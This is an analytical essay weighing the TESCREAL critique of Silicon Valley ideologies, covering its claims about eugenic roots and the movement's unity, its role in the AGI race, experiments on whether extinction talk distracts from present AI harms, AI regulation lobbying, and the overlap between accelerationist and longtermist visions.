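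In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres cites the present movement's connections to people who have expressed racist, xenophobic, ableist or classist views, as well as its origins. This is the right kind of evidence to add, but the examples are uneven. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists admire, wrote that "dysgenics is real", though probably too slow to be apocalyptic. This is direct evidence of what an influential member believes. The example of the podcaster Sam Harris is weaker. Harris defended Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that many scholars condemn as scientific racism. MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord later appeared on Harris's podcast, and Harris praised MacAskill's book. This may show that the four were too relaxed about whom they associated with, but it does not show that MacAskill agrees with Murray, since two such links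 could connect almost any two public intellectuals.

Other writers have extended the claim of eugenic roots from transhumanism to the fear of AI. *Whose Safety?* applies it to the AI safety movement as a whole and, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, argues that the "humanity" in these visions of the future leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the dispute between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports that some ethics researchers trace all alignment concerns to eugenics.

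That goes too far, because the worry about controlling intelligent machines predates the Extropians. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, the same year as Huxley's sketch, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described what is now called the alignment problem, warning that anyone who builds a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. It is fair to ask whether safety researchers pay enough attention to Black people's interests, but answering that requires looking at the researchers' work.

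*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a forum post by a defender of effective altruism, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of millenarianism to theological arguments about determinism and the Second Coming in the early and middle twentieth century. That history may be right, but it would not refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's presidency does not refute Bostrom.

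### Founders, members, beliefs and action

Seven ideologies could count as one movement because they share founders, members, or beliefs, or because their members act together. Torres tends to treat these four reasons as one. In a 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres compared the ideologies to suburban sprawl, saying that each new movement grew out of earlier ones until there were no clear borders between them.

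The careers of founders such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky are good evidence of a link between most of the seven ideologies. Effective altruism fits less well. Torres suggests seeing it as the result of rationalists turning to ethics. However, its first organisation, Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009, asked members to give a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. Ord's inspiration was the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief, a conclusion one can reach without any interest in AI or immortality.

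Cosmism is the other ideology whose place in the acronym is doubtful. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist, although cosmism is supposed to be one of the seven parts of his ideology. Brennan treats it as a near-synonym of extropianism. Torres has defended the inclusion of transhumanism in a way that could also apply to cosmism. When Sirius asked how common the beliefs were in Silicon Valley, Torres conceded that many people there "wouldn't even use the word transhumanism", but thought that many would say yes if asked whether they supported re-engineering the human organism. Similarly, somebody may hope that our descendants will fill the galaxy without ever having heard of *A Cosmist Manifesto*. This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the claim. If hardly anyone belongs to a cosmist movement, cosmism can be part of the bundle only as a set of beliefs,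 and then one needs to know who holds them.

Membership clearly overlaps, but the overlap can be lopsided. If there were 100 cosmists, all of them among 10,000 effective altruists, then 100% of cosmists would be effective altruists but only 1% of effective altruists would be cosmists. A list of famous people who belong to several movements is evidence about the first percentage, but not the second. The leaders may also be unusual, since someone who helped found three movements is likely to have stronger and stranger opinions than a casual participant.

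Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist community, thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Their main objection is that Torres treats the bundle as monolithic, as if anybody who accepts one idea must accept the rest. In Brennan's experience, it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Members call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument to its conclusion. Some stop before accepting that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets.

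Brennan also accuses Torres of confusing discussion with belief. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres takes this as a sign of where the ideology leads. Brennan replies that moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases to find out where their principles break down, and that nobody can act on this one. The reply is fair but incomplete, because Yudkowsky did say which option he preferred, and Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some conclusions that philosophers only discuss.

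Torres has conceded much of this variety. Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine from about 2007 to 2010, recalled that people then talked mostly about longer lives and other enhancements, and hardly ever about sacrificing the living for trillions of future people. Torres said that sounded right, and thought transhumanists had at first cared about their own fate but shifted towards the far future during the 2000s as they realised how large it could be. Torres also agreed that there are left-wing and Mormon transhumanists, and said the term TESCREAL was meant to describe the techno-utopianism that some of the movements had produced and "to gesture at the worst aspects of that".

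That last remark is a problem for the claim that the seven ideologies are one movement. A bundle made by selecting the worst parts of seven movements will of course be bad. Torres replies that the worst parts have become the most influential, because the most powerful people hold the most radical views. This may well be true, and it would matter even if most members were mild and sensible. But it is a claim about a few leaders and donors, and "TESCREAList" also covers thousands of other people.

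The claim that the seven ideologies act together has the least support. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the AI projects that effective accelerationists want to speed up. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Brennan on Bay Area parties at which half the guests believe the other half "is driving humanity extinct". The remark is good evidence that these people share a social scene but are not pursuing one plan.

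Torres told the same outlet that "family disputes can be vicious" but that the parties share almost everything else. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compared the camps to sects or denominations. Brennan partly agreed, saying that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans. The comparison is apt, but it makes the claim difficult to test. If both cooperation and hostility count as evidence that the camps are one family, nothing they do could count against it. Torres would need to say in advance what conduct would count as leaving the family. Trying to get a law passed that would close the other side's laboratories seems a reasonable candidate.

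### The charge of conspiracy theory

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made the harshest criticism early on, in their June 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a democratic socialist and a transhumanist. He and Sennesh accuse Gebru and Torres of promoting the theory that Silicon Valley's elites, backed by a global network of companies, universities and nonprofits, are invested in a toxic set of ideas, and of linking those ideas to racism and right-wing politics. They say this style of analysis has a long history and always misleads.

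Hughes and Sennesh also argue that the acronym leaves out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. They say that by condemning all seven together, the critics discourage people on the left from thinking about the future at a time when new technologies make it urgent to do so. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the critics' objections to the ideologies and more of their objections to the elites. They were still arguing against the acronym two years later, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

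Gebru and Torres's argument is not a conspiracy theory, because it doesn't require anyone to have coordinated in secret. They rely mainly on published books, reported donations and public conferences, and people who read the same books and fund each other's projects can push in one direction without planning it together. The complaint about connecting dots is stronger against particular passages, such as the one that links MacAskill to Murray through a podcast.

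The complaint about the missing left wing is stronger. Torres answered it by telling Sirius that Hughes had been "somewhat influential" but that his influence was minor compared with Bostrom's. That is probably right about who shaped the AI companies. But Hughes is a committed transhumanist who ran a transhumanist institute for years and rejects the politics that Torres attributes to the bundle. Transhumanism therefore does not commit anyone to that politics, even if the richest transhumanists often hold it.

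Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, raised a different objection in an email to Religion News Service. He called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI that do not fit. He also said it has received little serious academic engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept is fairly new and that people are using it more and more. Torres added that whether it is polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be a bit upset about a movement they consider dangerous and often racist. This reply addresses the tone but not the alleged omissions, which matter more because leaving out contrary evidence would weaken the history whatever its tone.

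### Counting believers, and worry outside the bundle

Much of this argument is about how many people hold which beliefs, but the people making it rely mostly on whom they have met. They all know the scene well, but each has met a different part of it. Brennan says that partial believers are "not uncommon", and that many people in the technology industry, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies. Torres told Sirius of a "strong suspicion" that longtermist ideas pervaded Silicon Valley, and noted that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff had heard similar ideas when he talked to tech billionaires.

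A survey could settle part of the question, but it would have to ask the same people about all seven ideologies. The claim that the ideologies form a bundle is a claim about how strongly accepting one is correlated with accepting the others, and separate percentages for longtermism and transhumanism cannot show that. If 80% of a community accepted each ideology, the share accepting all seven could still vary widely. It would be 80% if the same people said yes every time, but only about 21% (0.8^7) if the answers were independent of one another. It could even be zero, because seven groups of dissenters, each with 20% of the members, are enough to include everybody at least once.

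There is better data on whether people worry about AI without subscribing to the TESCREAL ideologies. In late 2023, for the paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has close ties to the rationalists, so insiders wrote the questions. But she chose respondents by where they had published, and most researchers attend machine learning conferences because of their work, not because of these ideologies.

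Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known individual case, said when he left Google in 2023 that he had come to think digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because thousands of copies of a program can each learn something different and share it at once. Someone could accept this argument about hardware without wanting to extend human lifespans or colonize space. Yoshua Bengio said that ChatGPT's abilities had made him revise his estimate of how soon human-level AI might arrive. Gebru attributes the two men's change of mind to contact with people from the movements. That contact may explain why they took up the question when they did, but it does not make their reasons transhumanist.

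Concern is also common among the general public. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported in November, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most of these people are surely not TESCREALists, so the poll shows that people can share this fear without accepting the rest of the ideologies. It cannot show that the fear arose independently, because many of them more likely picked it up from TESCREALists, through newspapers and open letters, or else from films about killer robots. The 73% also includes people who were only somewhat concerned, which is a much milder worry than that of an effective altruist who has changed careers over the same fear.

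It is harder to tell which religious leaders fear extinction from AI. Pope Leo discussed AI in a 2026 encyclical, which Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, reads as an attempt to counter the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture. If Schneider is right, the Pope is closer to Torres on this point than to Yudkowsky. A church can be alarmed about what AI does to work, war or human dignity without expecting a superintelligence to kill everyone, and a poll or petition about AI worries in general doesn't distinguish between these concerns.

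## Whether these ideas drove the race to AGI and hid present harms

The claim that the seven ideologies motivate the race to AGI does not depend on their being one movement, because even a small, quarrelsome group can change history if it includes the right donors. Torres put the claim boldly to Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. Torres said that capitalism is "a big part of the equation" and explains much of what Google, Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg do, but that people founded the AI companies "almost entirely because of these utopian ideologies", with Meta as a possible exception.

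The critics' second causal claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now and so helps companies avoid answering for it. The evidence on this claim is better because researchers have run experiments on it.

### How safety thinkers helped to start the labs

In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Konstantinou writes that Shane Legg of DeepMind first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Yudkowsky, who in his youth had wanted to hasten the singularity, also organised the 2010 Singularity Summit and introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. That introduction led Thiel to put in $2.25 million as DeepMind's first major investor. Google later bought the company for somewhere between $400 million and $650 million.

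OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Thiel and Altman had been discussing DeepMind's progress. Altman later wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI" than anyone else. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) recalls that he also called Yudkowsky "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a man who would hate the compliment, so one should discount the superlative. But the evidence for Legg's debt and for the introduction to Thiel does not depend on Altman's word.

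Anthropic's links to effective altruism include staff and governance as well as early funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. When Anthropic named the first five trustees of the body that would later elect most of its board, one of them ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist projects. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said she does not identify with the term "effective altruism".

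These links are real, but they support two different explanations of why people build AGI. In Torres's account, they build it because they want utopia. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly said that AGI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it before careless ones did. That reason does not depend on transhumanism. The founders may have wanted utopia as well (Altman often sounds as if he does), but the documents about OpenAI's founding are at least as much about fear of Google as about utopia.

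Much of Yudkowsky's influence ran against his intentions. Transformer's *Book Review* describes his warnings about AI's power as "intoxicating" to people who then wanted to build it. Similarly, a chemist who warns that a compound is explosive may interest arms manufacturers, and the warning is then a cause of the weapon but not anyone's motive for making it. Thiel and Yudkowsky have since parted company. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

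### Whether the race would have happened anyway

The wish to build a machine as clever as a person is much older than the extropians. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The seven movements also didn't supply most of the technology. In 2012, researchers in Toronto who were trying to recognise objects in photographs showed what deep neural networks could do, using chips designed for video games. In 2017, Google researchers who wanted better machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody would probably have built large language models even if Yudkowsky had never worked on AI.

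They might have done it later, though, and without calling it a step towards AGI. The movements supplied money and recruits when the goal embarrassed most scientists. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI's recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because the idea was so "heretical" that it put off nearly everyone except original thinkers. The recruits often took less money than competitors offered, which is evidence of ordinary scientific ambition. Altman's account is also evidence that the field would not have organised itself around AGI in 2015 without a push from outside.

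Profit explains the later years better than the early ones. Generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022, which gave executives a reason to pursue it even if they had never heard of cosmism. The best natural test of ideology against money came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included people with effective altruist ties, dismissed Altman. Prospect described the dispute as one that appeared to set believers in AI doom against accelerationists. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The test isn't clean, because the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it, but the board failed to keep him out even though it had the legal power to close the company.

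National rivalry is harder to separate from the ideologies because they helped start it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no evident connection to the Bay Area movements, also says it aims to build AGI. It may have adopted the goal because American companies had made it respectable. American executives now cite China as a reason to hurry. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), they went from warning about rogue AI to calling Chinese AI the greater threat, which favours momentum over caution.

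Some writers think money and belief both matter. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital depends on promises that are large, distant and vague, and that longtermism supplies them. A company that promises a machine able to do anything, at some unspecified date, can miss every interim target and still raise money, whereas a company that promises better insulin fails visibly if the insulin does not work. Longtermism also lets investors present extreme risk-taking as a duty to future generations. This account is plausible, and it explains why sincere believers and cynical investors get on so well. But it was built to explain hype, and AI systems have since become much more useful than we would expect from hype alone.

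Studies of what executives say can provide a little evidence about their motives. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina coded each text sentence by sentence and calculated two scores. The first is the difference between the amount of language for the doctrine and the amount against it. The second is the smaller amount as a percentage of the larger, which distinguishes authors who argue both sides from those who argue only one. A text with 40 points for the doctrine and 10 against would score 30 on the first and 25% on the second.

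The executives differed widely. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, their language became more polarised and, on the whole, more favourable to the doctrine. They often mentioned risks only as a lead-in to proposing more technology. The timing fits the profit explanation fairly well, because the launch changed the executives' commercial prospects but gave them no obvious reason to change their philosophy. But the sample is only 14 texts, and executives write for investors, regulators and recruits. Pérez-Urbina describes the scores as rough guides to patterns in the writing, not measures of what anyone believes.

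Private documents and choices that involve a personal sacrifice are better evidence of motives. Both suggest that the ideologies were important between about 2010 and 2016, when they affected who founded the laboratories and when. Torres told Midlane that utopian ideologies provide "the other half of the explanatory picture". Half seems fair for those years, but it is too much for 2026, because Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would keep trying to build AGI even if every longtermist in the industry resigned.

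### Becker's "useful idiots" and the charge of distraction

Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that the people warning of an existential threat were often the same people who had invested in AI companies, and she called the warnings a diversion. In the Midlane interview, Torres said that longtermism gives billionaires a moral excuse to ignore poor people and pursue their own projects, as they want to do anyway. A 2023 essay in Noema listed work that might suffer if regulators and researchers worried about a rogue superintelligence, including work on mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

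Adam Becker, a science writer and astrophysicist, makes the charge most pointedly. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space settlement. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech billionaires are making a risky bet with humanity's future* lists what he thinks the plans share: certainty that technology can solve any problem, a belief that growth must never stop, and a nearly religious wish for transcendence. Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which implies that the two men are sincere but that their efforts serve somebody else's ends.

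Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* reports Becker's argument that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve everything. Both groups tell the public that the machines will have godlike power. Becker finds in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the same "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that chief executives offer. In a conversation published in Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he and Karpf also object that the book never properly defines intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably helping those companies by "accidentally hyping their wares".

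Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are less charitable. In *The AI Con* (2025) they grant that some signatories of public warnings are worried, but say that others use the supposed danger to advertise their products or raise money. "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster," they write. The Religion News Service article gives another example, a Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Alexa+ in which the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Perhaps Amazon was using danger to sell the product, but it may equally have been joking about a fear it needed customers to overcome.

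Evidence of sincerity cannot settle the dispute between Becker and the people he criticizes, because he says that even honest warnings help the industry. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes the note that the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, in which Coxon says that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone and that this "is not a marketing stunt". Giving up such a job is good evidence against Bender and Hanna's account of Coxon, but not against Becker's argument.

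Becker needs evidence of the ideas' effects. His best example is the early history of DeepMind, when an organisation set up by a man who worried about superintelligence helped the founders get their first large investment. Later events support him less. A book that asks governments to ban a product is hard to see as an advertisement for it, and Thiel evidently no longer finds Yudkowsky useful.

Critics and safety advocates also disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and no study of attention can resolve that. People who call extinction a distraction have usually already decided that it won't happen. When Anthropic employees warned in September 2026 that their technology might kill billions of people within a few years, Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create a superintelligence.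 If he is right, any time regulators spend on the subject is wasted, but if there is a one in ten chance that he is wrong, that time may be very well spent.

### Testing the claim about attention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the charge into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion.

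They are persuasive on the second premise. Attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to its others, and they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, held steady or grew as extinction became a public topic in 2023. Gebru's own institute received $1.1 million from the Ford Foundation that August. They are less persuasive about hype. They write that they see no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment, and that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. That is probably true of the 2023 boom, but they overlook DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders and first backers got much of their interest from talk of existential risk.

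Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the prose the same across groups.

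Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen.

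| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average. Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only one clearly distinguishable from zero goes against the distraction claim.

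The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the threshold after adjustment. The third study was larger and found a small effect in the opposite direction, so the second study's result may well have been chance. But participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, which may have reminded them how many immediate harms there are.

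A larger limitation is that people rating dangers don't have to choose between them. Someone can give nine out of ten to every danger on the list, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. News coverage gives some indirect evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists concentrate on tangible harms to society. Misinformation, for instance, is more prominent in the news than in a repository of risks that academics have written about, where it ranks seventh.

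### Who backed and who fought the laws

Lobbying is a better guide to what companies want than their statements are. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the same month that he signed several bills on deepfakes, which are a present harm. If the distraction claim were right, we would expect nearly the opposite.

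In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The ban would have covered laws on discrimination and deepfakes as well as any on catastrophic risk. Large technology companies and Andreessen's investment firm lobbied for it. AI safety organisations fought it alongside civil rights and child protection groups, and forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

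That September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it and industry associations opposed it. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots, after a campaign by parents of teenagers who had died by suicide. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on large models similar to SB 53, in December. By then a campaign fund with more than $100 million in commitments had picked the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

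AI companies' investors spend heavily to defeat politicians who act on warnings of catastrophe, which they would be unlikely to do if those warnings protected the companies from regulation. Anthropic complicates this argument because it both issues warnings and supports some of the laws. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and an ally of the accelerationists, accused it of using fear to get rules that suit it. Bender and Hanna make a similar criticism from the left. A company may both believe in a danger and like rules that its smaller rivals would find expensive.

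Some evidence supports the critics. Three of the four sessions on risk at the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and one dealt with society, democracy and rights. SB 53 does not cover bias or the treatment of data workers. Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024, then in 2025 postponed it until June 2026. But the pressure for delay came from businesses worried about cost, whose case did not depend on claims about superintelligence.

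### The charge that the critics misled the left

Some writers make the reverse accusation, that critics of AI doom have distracted their own side. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing intellectuals have talked themselves into ignoring a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* describing chatbots as little more than machines for rearranging text. In autumn 2025, *N+1* predicted that progress, "already slowing", would stall. A few weeks later, three companies released much stronger models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech when he tries to discuss advanced AI in left-leaning circles.

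The article traces this view to a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell that compared language models to "stochastic parrots". It holds Bender mostly responsible and does not blame the TESCREAL critique. Transformer belongs to a journalism centre that takes money from funders concerned about AI risk, so it is not neutral in this dispute, but the quotations are damaging regardless of who collected them.

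Gebru and Torres's argument about testing doesn't support the view that AI is weak, but their history of the ideologies is easier to misuse. A reader who learns that fear of superintelligence came from a sect with eugenic ancestors may conclude that they don't need to look at what the systems can do. Nobody knows how many readers have concluded this, because nobody has run an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's with articles about TESCREAL. Politicians on the left seem to have resisted this conclusion better than the magazines have. Bernie Sanders has complained that Congress discusses AI far too little, and Bores told Transformer that his constituents come to him worried about what AI can do.

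## How far accelerationists and safety advocates want the same future

Andreessen's firm helps fund campaigns against politicians who act on warnings like Yudkowsky's, yet Torres thinks the two men want much the same future. Torres made the case at length in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Altman. The article asks readers to picture a five-foot-square map of ideologies, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres puts the first two so close together because their visions of the future are "more or less identical".

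Torres mostly used "effective altruism" to mean longtermism, since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and take little interest in AGI. The claim therefore covers Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Yudkowsky, but not everybody who is afraid of AI. Torres also grants that longtermists and accelerationists disagree about more than how risky AGI is. Longtermists want governments to regulate it, whereas accelerationists trust the market. The founders of e/acc also want to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise moral value, which is roughly the total amount of happy experience.

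### What the accelerationists wrote

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said he had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" and that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

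Beff set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how life began. England proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs more of the energy and turns it into waste heat. Life does this well, and intelligent life does it better because it can find new sources of energy. Verdon thinks an economy of competing companies does it better still. He concludes that the universe favours civilisations that grow, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping them. In practice this means building AGI and climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Torres objects that England's theory is speculative and doesn't extend to economics, and that people can't work out what they ought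 to do from what the universe tends to do.

Verdon's case against regulation rests partly on the statistician R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population of AI systems double in number every year and the other half only replace themselves. Average fitness is 1.5, and the variance in fitness is 0.25. A year later the doublers make up two thirds of the population, so the average has risen to about 1.67. The rise equals the variance divided by the old average (0.25/1.5). If every system copied itself at the same rate, the variance would be zero and the average would not change. Verdon infers that regulators, by making everyone behave alike, stop civilisation from adapting. But "fitness" in the theorem means only the number of copies, so the arithmetic is the same whether the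 doublers help people or harm them.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, puts Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron saints" but describes a more familiar future. AI is a "universal problem solver" that will help find new cures. Energy becomes so plentiful that physical goods cost as little as pencils, and the population grows to 50 billion or more before people settle other planets. Andreessen insists that "we are not Utopians", because he believes in taking people as they are and making changes at the margin. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagrees, and is right at least that the future Andreessen describes is utopian. Andreessen's denial is mainly about how to reach that future, which he wants to leave to markets rather than a central plan.

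### The visions compared

A vision of the future has parts, and people can agree about some of them and not others.

| Part of the goal | Andreessen | Verdon, writing as Beff | Longtermists and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress in general | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for a few dangerous technologies |
| Cures for disease and ageing | Disease | Not discussed | Both |
| Enhanced or uploaded minds | Enhanced | Minds must leave biology to reach the stars | Both, at least as options |
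| Settling space | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vast numbers of digital minds | Speaks only of people | Implied | Yes, for several of them |
| Superintelligence as the means | Yes, without delay | Yes, without delay | Yes, but only once it is safe |
| Humans keep control | Always | Not a goal | Successors should at least share human values |

Torres is right about the first row. A Twitter user once asked what to call people who are "e/acc" about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the word was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, describes himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. MacAskill worries that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon thinks stagnation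 is more dangerous than growth.

The camps also agree about space, but the futures they describe differ in scale. Torres quotes Ord's estimate that civilisation controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the planet's full capacity. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiply it by 1,000. If reaching the American level multiplied the total by five, the result would be 6 × 10^16 watts, or half the planet's capacity. Ord suggests adding a level to the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe, 4 × 10^46 watts, which is nearly 10^30 times as much. Describing that level doesn't mean Ord wants to reach it, and Andreessen also talks of driving energy "to infinity". Still, Ord has written about a much bigger future than Andreessen has, though Ord is the more cautious of the two. MacAskill does endorse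 expansion, because he thinks that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good".

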